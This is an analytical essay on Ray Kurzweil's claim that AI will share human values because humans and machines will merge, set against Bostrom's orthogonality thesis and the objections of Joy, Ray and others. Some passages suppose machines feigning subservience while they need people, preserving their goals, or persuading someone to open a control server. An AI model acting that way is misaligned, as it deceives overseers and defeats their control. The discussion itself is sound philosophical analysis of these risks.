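# Ray Kurzweil's claim that AI will share our values because it will be us

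## The benevolence question and Kurzweil's forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day exceed people at every kind of thinking, including planning, persuasion and the design of better machines. The benevolence question is whether such an AI would act for people's good, and what would make it do so. The question is still open, and it matters a great deal because people could not count on stopping or correcting a machine that outthought them. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) gathered views from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, among them Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has written about the future of machines since the 1980s.

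Most people who ask whether AI will be benevolent picture humans and machines as separate parties. Kurzweil instead forecasts a merger, in which human brains and machine intelligence join until nobody can draw a line between them. He infers from this that AI will hold human values, because it will be human. This inference is the merger argument. Someone could accept the forecast and still doubt the argument.

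### Why expect machines to be good?

A common answer to the benevolence question is that goodness comes with intelligence. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) traces this hope to our picture of intelligent people, whom we like to think of as wise, benevolent and roughly like us in their beliefs and motives. On this view, a machine intelligent enough to run the world would also see that it ought to run it well, without anyone having to do anything special to make that happen.

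The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the denial of this view its usual name, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as it can. It would use its intelligence to pursue that goal, and being intelligent would not make it lose interest.

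Bostrom's argument depends on using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pain, except for pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Philosophers may well call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom argues similarly that even if some moral facts move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

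The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which are likely. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that draws on science fiction to improve how robots behave, reports that systems appear to gain common sense as they approach general intelligence, which would make the paperclip story improbable. This is some evidence about the kinds of system people build now. It seems to count against the thesis, but it does not show that a clever mind with strange goals could not exist.

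*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the paperclip story. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what a creature learns depends on what it must do to survive and flourish, and its intelligence involves values from the start. Bostrom would accept much of this, since he expects even an evolved alien to care about food, injury or offspring, but he argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Even where values and intelligence do arise together, the values may serve only the creature that has them.

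If intelligence does not supply good goals, someone has to build them in, which is the second kind of answer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have human welfare as a final goal. Bostrom notes that if designers could give a machine a lasting goal, we could at least predict that it would pursue that goal, and do so more resourcefully as it became more intelligent. But he thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human-like values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "friendly AI" for a machine whose goals stay good for people even as it rewrites itself. Bostrom's paper gives a reason to think that goals might survive such rewriting. An agent will get more of what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason to protect its present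 goals. This would help preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

Kurzweil answers that the machines will be us. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he argues that machine intelligence "should still be considered human" because it comes entirely from a civilization that people and their machines have built together, and because its design will draw at least in part on a working, human-made version of the brain. He had already called the machines human in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he made the case at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

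Kurzweil's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. A mind descended from human minds would be one point on Bostrom's graph, and it might have human goals. Bostrom lists inheritance among the ways to predict what a superhuman machine would want, giving the example of a faithful computer copy of a human brain, but he urges caution because the copying or later enhancement could corrupt the original's values. Kurzweil adds a forecast that AI will normally descend from human minds, and his merger argument can be no stronger than that forecast.

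### The inventor and his law

Kurzweil came to forecasting through engineering. He earned a degree in computer science and literature from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970, and in 1974 he founded a company whose software could recognize print in any typeface. According to MIT News, he found a use for it after a chance meeting with a blind man on an airplane in 1975. This led to the 1976 Kurzweil Reading Machine, which the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Raymond Kurzweil* describes as the first device to turn print into computer speech. Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil* reports that he also made the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition system and won a $500,000 prize in 2001. By 2025 he was a principal researcher at Google.

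Kurzweil became interested in timing through his work as an inventor. He writes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, and that an inventor has to design for the world that will exist when the product comes out. In the 1970s he began to model how electronics, memory and communications improve over time. These models led to what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

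The law covers biological evolution as well as technology. Kurzweil holds that such processes speed up because each stage provides the tools for the next: DNA made brains possible, brains made technology possible, and engineers now use computers to design computers. On his chart of major events, two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Because he thinks technology continues biological evolution, he sees machine intelligence as the next stage of the process that produced people, which already inclines him to count it as one of us.

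For information technology the law comes with a number. Computing power per dollar, along with many similar measures, doubles about every year:

2^10 ≈ 1 thousand (10 years); 2^20 ≈ 1 million (20 years); 2^30 ≈ 1 billion (30 years).

Kurzweil thinks people badly underestimate exponential growth because any short stretch of the curve looks like a straight line. He tells of a man whose lake has lily pads that double every few days. When they cover less than one percent of the water, the man decides it is safe to go on vacation. After seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead.

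In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil addresses two obvious objections to such a law. The first is that every technology hits a limit. He agrees, but holds that approaching a limit pushes people to find a replacement. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and transistors took over. He counts the integrated circuit, the chip in today's computers, as the fifth such technology in a row, and expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow. The second objection is that nobody can foresee which project or company will succeed. Kurzweil compares this to a gas, in which the path of any one molecule is unpredictable but the gas as a whole follows reliable laws.

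Kurzweil also describes a slower trend: the rate at which one basic technical approach replaces another, which he estimates doubles about every ten years. By his reckoning, this is still enough to fit about 20,000 years of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, into the twenty-first century.

### From brain scans to 2045

Kurzweil estimates that a computer needs about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second to do what a human brain does. This is close to the brain's hundred trillion connections multiplied by the 200 or so operations each can carry out per second. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed around 2010 and thousand-dollar machines by 2020. A machine would also need software to think, which he expected to come from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail and work out how each region does its job. By 2005 they had modeled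 a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions. Scanning resolution was doubling every year, so Kurzweil expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

The aim at this stage is to learn the brain's methods and add them to the other techniques of AI. Kurzweil expects this to produce what he calls strong AI, machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence in every area, by 2029. His test is the mathematician Alan Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Machines would then combine human skill at recognizing patterns with their own speed and exact memory. They could also pass everything they had learned to one another almost instantly, which people cannot do.

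Kurzweil expects three overlapping revolutions in the first half of the century, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), with strong AI as the robotics revolution. The merger also needs nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. For him its most important product is the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell or smaller. He expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before strong AI. Billions of nanobots would then travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons and with one another, adding fast artificial connections to the slow natural ones.

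Kurzweil's merger argument relies on yearly doubling. He calls thinking done by machines, inside or outside the human body, nonbiological intelligence. The biological part of a person's mind stays about the same size, while the nonbiological part doubles every year. If the machine part starts out a thousandth as powerful as the brain, it matches the brain after ten years and is a thousand times as powerful after twenty. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological portion of our intelligence to predominate in the 2030s.

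The last date in Kurzweil's forecast is 2045, when he expects the Singularity. He borrows the word from the physics of black holes, whose edges no outside observer can see past. He uses it for the period when machine intelligence, able to read and improve its own design, drives change too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

Kurzweil derives the year 2045 from a calculation. Ten billion human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy that much computing and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on it. One year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all the human brains alive today. Going from 10^16 calculations per second for a thousand dollars in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes about 33 doublings in 25 years, so doubling once a year would fall short by a factor of about 300. The forecast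 therefore requires the growth rate to rise. Kurzweil expects it to, because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money for its improvement.

### Three routes to merger

Kurzweil describes three ways in which people and machines come together, and human values would travel differently along each.

Engineers would model machines on the brain without altering anyone's brain. They would learn how human thinking works and build it into something new, so the machines would descend from humans. Kurzweil expects technology to take in more than reasoning, including the "emotional and moral intelligence of the human brain itself", as he writes in the first chapter of his 2005 book. Any values such a machine had would come from its makers understanding human morality well enough to reproduce it.

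With devices in the brain, the values start out in a living person and the machine parts are added gradually. Simple versions of these devices, called brain-computer interfaces, pass signals between a nervous system and a computer, and they already existed when Kurzweil was writing. Some patients with Parkinson's disease had implants that could receive new software from outside the body. At Duke University, Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues had taught monkeys to move a cursor with a joystick while sensors recorded their brain signals. When the researchers let the signals drive the cursor directly, the monkeys soon learned that they didn't need the joystick. The monkeys later controlled a robot by thought alone. Kurzweil's nanobots would extend this from movement to memory and reasoning, and would not require surgery.

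Copying a mind into a computer is usually called uploading. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes between replacing parts of the brain little by little and scanning the whole brain, loading the result into a computer and enhancing it there. Kurzweil estimates that scanning and loading requires 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times the figure for a machine with human-level skills, because the copy must keep the details that make someone a particular person. He considered the end of the 2030s a conservative date for success, and proposed checking the result with a personal version of Turing's test, in which a judge would try to tell the copy of Jane Smith from Jane Smith herself.

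Kurzweil puts more weight on moving a mind into a machine gradually, by continually adding devices to the brain. Nanobots would first take on routine work such as sensory processing, then skills, pattern recognition and logical analysis. By the 2040s, the artificial part of a mind would be billions of times more capable than the biological part, which would matter less and less. The person would have moved into the machine without noticing. Kurzweil grants that some people will prefer to stay as they are, and to them the merged minds would still be someone else.

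## 1999: The Age of Spiritual Machines calls the machines human

Whether a merged mind is still one of us depends partly on what "us" means, a question Kurzweil took up several years before he made his full case for the merger. Early in the prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicts that by the end of the twenty-first century people will no longer be the most intelligent and capable beings on Earth. He then qualifies the prediction, writing that its truth "depends on how we define human."

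*The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicts that machines will overtake humans sometime this century if "human" means a creature that thinks with biological neurons. If the word also covers minds that began as human minds, or that engineers modeled on them, the same machines with the same abilities count as human, and the most intelligent entities on Earth will still be human.

Kurzweil expects the definition of who we are to be the century's main political and philosophical issue. Lucas (2005), in *Kurzweil's Consciousness*, takes this as a hint that the book will try to supply the definition, and reads its first part as an attempt to define the human as an intelligent, sentient and spiritual creature. Nothing in that definition requires neurons, so a machine could meet it. In 2005, Kurzweil described the book's subject as the nature of human life in the future he was forecasting. But deciding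 that a machine counts as human would not tell us how it will treat people, since many humans have treated others very badly.

The prologue also includes a harder case, in which a man scans his brain and loads the result into his personal computer. The person in the machine remembers growing up in Brooklyn, going to college in Massachusetts, walking into the scanner and waking up in the computer. The man who walked out of the scanner agrees that the newcomer seems to have his memories and personality, but considers him an impostor. Kurzweil asks whether the two are the same consciousness and leaves the question open at this point. But he does predict that even computers that don't copy a particular person will seem to have personalities and purposes of their own, and that people will believe them when they claim to have spiritual experiences.

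### From servants to persons

The last part of the book devotes a chapter each to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, describing each year as though it had already arrived. After each description, Kurzweil talks with Molly, a fictional reader who lives through the century and reports on it.

In chapter 10, set in 2019, a $4,000 computer has about the raw calculating power of a human brain. People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. The machines still serve people, because people have programmed them to. The law also requires a human to take responsibility for every transaction, even one a machine started. But Kurzweil calls the machines "outwardly subservient to apparent human control", and adds that people make few decisions without significant help from them.

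That year Molly judges a Turing test. It takes her about twenty minutes to pick out the computer, which is called Sheila. Sheila talks about being angry with her daughter, and Molly, who has two children, doesn't find Sheila sympathetic enough.

Chapter 11 describes 2029, when a thousand dollars buys the computing capacity of a thousand brains and machines account for more than 99 percent of the combined computing capacity of people and machines. Surgeons can connect computers directly to the brain, and implants that improve sight, hearing, memory and reasoning are coming into use. According to *'Human' machines*, the Christian Science Monitor's summary of the book's predictions, most people use such implants in the 2020s. Engineers have derived the skills and personalities of many machines from studying the brain, and people think partly with machine parts. Kurzweil concludes that no sharp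 division remains between people and machines. The machines claim to be conscious, and most people accept the claim.

Molly now works with a commission that has to decide whom to count in the next census. Virtual persons can combine with one another or split into several personalities, so nobody knows how to count them. Her assistant George, who has become her partner, could submit thousands of personalities. Some machines say they used to be a particular person, but the commission regards them as imitations. For political reasons, it refuses to count anyone without at least some of their original neurons, although some people already do most of their thinking in their implants. A few machines get themselves counted anyway and seem to enjoy it.

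Molly would like a wider definition, mainly because of George, whom she finds "much wiser and gentler than anyone on the commission". She thinks George should count as human because he is good, whereas the merger argument is that AI will be good because it is human. Her reasoning seems safer, since she has known George for at least ten years and can judge him by his behavior.

Human responsibility has become something of a formality. George invents a method for tiny medical robots to detect imbalances among cells, but Molly holds the patent because he has no legal standing. When an industry group challenges it, the case goes to a virtual magistrate, officially an agent of a human judge. But Molly says the virtual magistrates make most of the decisions because the issues are too complicated for anyone else. She also says that machines don't carry out significant decisions without reviewing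 them first.

### Molly in 2099

Chapter 12 forecasts the merger of humans and machines. By then, researchers have scanned and understood the whole brain, and machines built entirely from extended models of human intelligence claim to be human. "Software-based humans" vastly outnumber people who still think with neurons, nearly all of whom use implants.

Molly has gone over to what she calls the other side. She looks twenty again, though the body she shows Kurzweil is a projection made by a swarm of microscopic robots. She and George have merged, which she compares to the joining of two societies. Kurzweil asks if this was like a female spider devouring the male. She says that George was the big spider, with a mind like a large solar system. The two always share everything they know and can separate only their outer layers, which she describes as their personalities. She has kept her old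 personality for sentimental value, and she has others too. Her favorites are ones George made up.

Kurzweil presses her on whether she is really Molly. Her scan happened bit by bit over a decade, and she clearly remembers her life before it. He points out that the original Molly could have gone on living and developed differently. She answers that "we" settled that issue at least twenty years ago. He objects that she would naturally think so now that she is on the other side. She replies that everyone is, then corrects herself to "not quite everyone".

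Much of her old life survives. She still enjoys a virtual hamburger, tells him it doesn't come from a cow, and loses her appetite when she remembers a friend who likes to appear as one. She composes music partly to stay close to her children, who are nearly ninety. She meditates, and finds peace no easier to reach than she did a century earlier. She says her pleasures still have their old foundation but are vastly expanded. If merged people turned out like this, the merger argument would look fairly good.

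Molly's account of a recurring dream is less reassuring. She walks through an endless row of empty buildings, and the dream ends in dread. Then the dread goes away and she finds that she can't think about the dream. Kurzweil suggests that some antidepression algorithm is at work. When she wonders about overriding it, he says that might be hard, and she answers "Alas." If he is right, software she hadn't identified until he spoke is changing what she feels and what she can think about, and she may not be able to turn it off. She also mentions regulations that require at least three recent backup copies of every mind, one of them held by the authorities, and a movement for the right to delete oneself completely. So whoever runs the system partly controls a merged person's mind.

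Kurzweil wrote both sides of these conversations, so they aren't evidence of what merged people would value. They do show he assumed that someone could join a far larger mind, which would contribute most of the knowledge and power, and remain more or less the same person.

### What the machines want

Kurzweil says little about the values of machines that have not merged with anyone, apart from a short argument in the prologue. He argues that people seem complicated partly because they have competing goals, including their values and emotions. Computers will become as complex as people, and engineers will base them at least partly on models of human intelligence, so they too will have goals with values and emotions built in. But he adds that these are "not necessarily the same values and emotions that humans exhibit."

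That clause is a serious concession, because the merger argument depends on machines inheriting human values, and Kurzweil allows here that they might not, in the same book that calls them human. In the same prologue he writes of machines with opinions and agendas of their own, and of "true competition" to human thought. He doesn't ask which values might differ, or how the differences would affect people.

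In chapter 7, Kurzweil expects machines built on the design of human thinking to worship, meditate and pray, as their human progenitors have done. This is the closest he comes to saying that machines will inherit a moral outlook, and it concerns their inner lives more than how they treat others. In chapter 8, he describes the computers of 1999 as "dependable, docile, and dumb" and expects them to remain dependable, but not docile or dumb.

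Chapter 11 explains why people in 2029 aren't alarmed. Their machines started out subservient and so have never shown a threatening "face", and out of political sensitivity the machines generally don't emphasize that they are superior. Both reasons concern how the machines appear, and a machine with quite different goals could be just as tactful, at least while it still needed people's cooperation. By 2099 the law has settled the basic rights of machines, but the forecast chapters never explain what kept the machines friendly after their programmed subservience ended.

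### Nanobots, Luddites and one sentence about robots

Kurzweil does discuss dangers, but mostly of a different kind, in which small machines multiply out of control or people misuse them.

The main discussion is in chapter 7, on bodies. Nanobots are useful only in the trillions, and building them one at a time would cost too much, so they will have to build copies of themselves. They also have to stop copying at some point, and if a software fault prevented that, they could consume anything that contains carbon, including every living thing. Defensive nanobots might destroy them, but would have to multiply at least as fast, and the conflict could do a lot of damage.

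Kurzweil then tries to reassure the reader by arguing that engineers already write very reliable software for autopilots and life-support systems, and that none of the world's tens of thousands of nuclear weapons has ever exploded by mistake. He admits that this is "not entirely convincing", coming from a software developer whose own products sometimes crash. He worries more about deliberate use than accidents, because an attacker could program nanoweapons to replicate only in enemy territory and so use them without committing suicide.

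These dangers recur throughout the forecast. In 2013 a former student in Oklahoma releases an engineered flu virus that kills sixteen thousand people. In 2029 Molly attends a conference on nanoscale disease agents, where one workshop covers protective nanobots that have resisted their communication protocols. This comes close to machines disobeying, but neither she nor Kurzweil dwells on it. By 2099, when minds are software, virus scans reportedly take up more than half of the computing on the Web.

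Chapter 8, on the year 1999, contains a section called "The New Luddite Challenge". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed the machines that were replacing them. The section opens with three paragraphs by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, an American terrorist who killed people with homemade bombs and wrote a manifesto against industrial society. Kaczynski asks readers to imagine machines that do everything better than people, and considers two cases.

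In one case, the machines make all their own decisions, and Kaczynski thinks nobody can guess how they would behave. He expects people would let machines decide more and more because the results were better, until society became too complicated for anyone to run without them and turning them off would amount to suicide. He doesn't expect machines to seize power or people to hand it over deliberately. In the other case, people keep control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems, and it no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless, or, if it were kind, look after them and keep them occupied with harmless hobbies, which Kaczynski compares to the life of domestic animals.

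This passage alarmed the computer scientist Bill Joy when he read part of the book before publication. Kurzweil's own reply to the passage is mostly about work. In 1870 about a third of Americans had jobs, and by 1998 about two thirds did, generally in more skilled positions. He argues that automation removes low-skilled jobs and adds high-skilled ones. He expects that jobs will eventually require more skill than any human can acquire, even with the best education, and concludes that people will be able to keep pace only if the species merges with its technology.

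So in 1999 Kurzweil presents merging with machines as a way to avoid falling behind them. Kaczynski's first case raises the different problem of what the machines will do once people depend on them. Implants might help someone keep up with a machine that had bad goals, but they wouldn't change its goals.

Kurzweil largely agrees with Kaczynski about human dependence on machines, and admits being surprised at how much of the manifesto he agreed with. Asked in the dialogue whether people have already reached that point, he says they have, except that the machines aren't yet intelligent enough. In chapter 11 he describes, without alarm, people realizing that they can no longer disengage their civilization from machine intelligence, which is much the situation Kaczynski warned about. The two disagree about whether the bad in technology outweighs the good. Kurzweil rejects the return to nature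 because too little nature remains for too many people. He thinks the gains are worth the risk, though he calls this a belief that he can't easily demonstrate. He answers "Yeah, basically" when his questioner asks if we are to risk the survival of the human race for a spiritual quest.

Reviewers could easily miss the question of what the machines would want. *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, a March 1999 review in the Christian Science Monitor, repeats Kurzweil's point that resistance is futile and calls his case persuasive. The reviewer worries that people are about to remake their own bodies and brains as they have remade the planet, but doesn't discuss whether the new minds would be good to anyone.

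Kurzweil does mention hostile robots in the epilogue, under the heading "Failure Modes", where he lists ways a species and its technology might destroy themselves before they merge: nuclear war, runaway nanobots, software viruses and engineered diseases. He warns in one sentence that any self-replicating robots that fail to follow Isaac Asimov's three laws, science-fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people, would be a grave danger, and that bad design or a programming error could produce them. Runaway nanobots get a section in chapter 7, part of the dialogue after it and a full paragraph in the epilogue, and the Luddites and Kaczynski get several pages. The fullest description of people at the mercy of machines whose behavior they can't predict is in Kaczynski's words. Kurzweil gives a planet like ours a better than even chance of surviving, and notes that people have always accused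 him of being an optimist.

Kurzweil's framing of the list may explain its proportions. He is describing how a species "together with its technology" might fail, and he treats the two as one party that survives or doesn't, so a conflict between them hardly fits. A few pages later he repeats that there is no distinction between our descendants and their technology.

### The people who say no

Some people in the forecast remain distinct. Molly calls them MOSHs, for "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", and Kurzweil, speaking to her from 1999, is one. In 2099 people without implants can't meaningfully take part in conversations with people who have them. Molly's talk with him suggests why. She has to slow down and give him most of her attention, and he couldn't follow her symphony, which is too fast and partly at frequencies he can't hear. She assures him that almost nothing is beyond a MOSH's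 comprehension, but when he questions her about copies of minds, she tells him he wouldn't understand. He reminds her of her assurance, and she admits to being confused.

Few MOSHs are left, and Molly says that anyone doing serious work has to be on the other side. One group is committed to staying unenhanced, inspired by a second manifesto that Kaczynski writes in prison. Molly has heard one of its leaders speak and is sure the woman must have at least one implant, which suggests that even opponents of enhancement now need some of it to make their case.

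Molly says that her kind have a lot of respect for MOSHs, then adds that the law requires it. "Grandfather legislation" protects MOSHs as part of what she calls a reverence for where we've been. Her "we" means the merged, looking back on their own past. MOSHs are human by anyone's definition, but they have no obvious part in deciding what happens next.

The people who declined to merge are also the ones the benevolence question is about, because they live alongside minds far more capable than their own, which they can neither follow nor overrule. Telling them that the machines are good because the machines are us would not help much, since they declined to become part of that "us". They depend on a law that the merged could presumably repeal, and on the merged people's fondness for their own origins. That may be enough, but it is close to the second of Kaczynski's cases, in which a kindly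 elite looks after everyone else. As the conversation ends, Molly thanks Kurzweil, without whom she wouldn't have existed. He says he hopes the others on her side will remember that too, and she promises to spread the word.

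## 2000 to 2002: Joy, Ray and Yudkowsky object

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 at a technology conference where both spoke. Afterwards Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument that he and Searle had started on a panel. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy recalls Kurzweil saying that progress would keep speeding up and that people would become robots or fuse with them "or something like that". Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

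Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was taken aback to hear a strong case for them from Kurzweil, a prolific inventor. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made Joy more uneasy because he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. The passage that troubled him most was by Kaczynski, and he began showing it to friends and watching their reaction when they learned who had written it.

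### Joy doubts that we would still be ourselves

Joy's essay appeared in Wired in April 2000. Most of it is about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, one robot or engineered germ can become many, and Joy feared that small groups would soon be able to cause destruction on a scale that had once taken a government. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up development of the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil was still arguing against this proposal in 2005.

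Joy discusses the merger itself in two short paragraphs. He describes a dream of gradually replacing ourselves with robotic technology and living almost forever by downloading our minds, which he says Kurzweil sets out elegantly. He then asks how likely we would be to remain ourselves, or even human. He thinks that life as a robot would probably have nothing recognizable in common with human life, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

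Whether a downloaded person is still the same person matters more to people considering being downloaded than to everyone else. If the copy of Jane Smith were not Jane Smith but cared about everything she cared about, her neighbors would have little to fear from it. The remark about children is therefore a stronger objection to the merger argument than the question about survival. If a robot's existence has nothing in common with ours, we have no particular reason to expect it to share our concerns.

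Joy doesn't really argue for his claim that a mind transferred to a machine would be nothing like a human being. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that he had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and had concluded that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. That seems a good reason to worry that the transfer would damage the mind, but it is a weaker reason to accept his claim.

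Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgment he trusted, and asked him about Kurzweil's picture of humans merging with robots. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. Joy wasn't entirely surprised, since Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as happy to accept a silicon body if it would let him live to 200. But people can get used to bad changes. A slow merger would be easier to accept than a sudden one, and for the same reason we would be less likely to notice if we had lost something important.

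Much of Joy's fear of robots came from another book, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who treated intelligent machines as separate from us and expected them to replace us. When a land bridge joined the Americas, Moravec wrote, northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans couldn't afford to live, though taxes on the robots might support people for a long while.

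Max More, a philosopher who wanted people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, responded about a month after Joy's essay with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complains that Joy had read Kurzweil's book but never discussed its very different and more plausible scenario, in which people gradually add computing to themselves and no rival species appears. More recommends a strategy from the software business, "embrace and extend". People should absorb each advance into their organizations and bodies as quickly as they can, to avoid a situation of us against them. "They become part of us," he writes.

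The complaint is a little unfair, because Joy's passage on downloading is about Kurzweil's scenario and mentions him by name, though More is right that Joy spends far longer on Moravec's. More's reply also shows that he doesn't expect merging to solve every problem. He wants preventive measures against "rogue AIs", which would be machines that had not become part of anyone. He also wants people to use the new technology to "debug human nature" by removing the irrational and destructive tendencies that our genes gave us. He is therefore relying on people to choose better values, rather than on their present values surviving the merger. This hope differs from Kurzweil's and may well be more sensible.

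Kurzweil published his own answer, *Promise and Peril*, in October (Kurzweil 2000). He says that he shares Joy's concerns, that he helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and that he often ends up defending Joy against people who think such technologies can't be built. He discusses engineered germs, then self-copying nanobots, then robots that come to exceed our own intelligence. He raises the benevolence question about these robots, granting that they could be very useful to people but asking whether we can count on them to stay "reliably friendly".

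He never returns to it, and the rest of the article is about how much technology to give up. Kurzweil thinks that banning a whole field would drive it underground, into the hands of terrorists and other irresponsible people, so he prefers what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another is a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which each nanobot has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil also takes some comfort from computer viruses, because he estimates their damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

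These precautions make sense against things that copy themselves without much thought, but they would do little to stop a robot smarter than its makers, which might persuade someone to open the server. Kurzweil also doesn't mention the merger of humans and machines, although he had published a book about it the year before and the article was an obvious place to say that the robots would be us.

In his last sentence, Kurzweil writes that we have to use these technologies to advance human values, even though there often seems to be "a lack of consensus" about them. This concession raises another difficulty for his merger argument, which concludes that AI will hold our values. People with opposed aims could all merge with machines, and would then have much more power to pursue those aims against one another.

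### Thomas Ray and the digital medium

In June 2002 the Discovery Institute Press published *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a collection in which critics of strong AI challenge Kurzweil and he responds. Thomas Ray, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, makes the objection most relevant to the merger argument. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, he argues that a digital mind would take its form from the digital medium and so would not think like a human. The fallacy in his title is the assumption that the way to make an intelligent machine is to copy a human mind.

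Ray compared this to the early days of cinema, when filmmakers recorded stage plays because they didn't yet understand what film could do. He had seen virtual worlds with the same fault. In one, a visitor walked down a street to a record store and found racks of CDs and an escalator, though a virtual store doesn't require any walking. He thought an online store like Amazon, which ignores physical location, made better use of the medium.

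Kurzweil had written in 1999 that, given a good enough scan of a brain, we would need "only to literally copy it". Ray replies that the brain is a chemical organ. Some of its signals pass between two particular cells, but others are hormones that arrive in the blood, or a gas that drifts through the surrounding tissue. The blood supply keeps the brain alive and also carries some of its messages, so an engineer can't separate the life support from the thinking. Ray expects that copying every part in metal would produce an intricate sculpture that did nothing a brain does.

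To build a machine that worked like a brain, engineers would have to understand what each brain process accomplishes and invent an electronic equivalent. Ray thinks this would take a deep understanding of the brain and many devices that didn't exist. He also calls it impossible, whether the goal is to copy one person's brain or only to learn the brain's methods and reuse them. These claims conflict, and his reasons mostly support the weaker one, that it would be very hard.

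His better argument is a thought experiment in which we are all robots, with metal bodies and silicon brains, and have never heard of carbon-based life. One of us brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and a few dissolved minerals, and asks whether anyone could build a computer out of it. The engineers might suggest molecular switches, or something like DNA. Ray is sure they would never think of neurons, let alone a brain that needs blood, a digestive system and a whole ecology to feed it. He thinks we are in the same position when we ask what sort of mind a computer could have.

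Ray distinguished between having as much computing power as a brain, performing as well as a human mind, and thinking the way a human mind does. He accepted that machines would probably match the brain's computing power someday, but doubted that their performance would follow, because packing more components onto a chip doesn't help anyone write the enormously complicated software. That doubt looks weak today, but he also expected any digital intelligence that did arrive to be unlike ours even if it performed as well, and this second view doesn't depend on the first.

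Ray favored evolution as the route to machine intelligence. He wanted to set aside spare computer time as a wildlife reserve where programs could evolve without engineers deciding their purpose. He admitted that programs evolved so far held at most a few thousand bits of genetic information. He thought any intelligence that emerged this way would be "fundamentally alien" and would complement human abilities instead of duplicating them, so he didn't mean the phrase as a warning.

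He also remarks that Kurzweil would probably be content with any route to higher intelligence, human-like or not. That may be true of Kurzweil's forecast, which requires only that machines surpass us on schedule. But the merger argument depends on the route, because Kurzweil expected machines to acquire emotional and moral intelligence along with everything else engineers learned from the brain. If engineers build strong AI by some other method, the machines would not acquire these qualities from the brain, and would be good to people only if someone made them so.

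Ray missed ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the book that July, but several of Kurzweil's answers to other participants address Ray's objection. Kurzweil said that nothing inherent in biological systems prevents nonbiological ones from emulating them. He also thought that the brain's design is less complicated than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 24 million, and only half of those describe the brain. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from partly random wiring and from learning. If Kurzweil is right, engineers have far less to work out than Ray feared, though even a short description can be very hard to understand.

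Kurzweil relied most on a slippery slope argument. Some people already had implants in the inner ear to restore hearing, or in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and nobody called them less than fully human. He saw no clear line between these implants and a mind with no biological parts, so he expected people to accept nonbiological intelligence as human, though he was careful to call this a political and psychological prediction.

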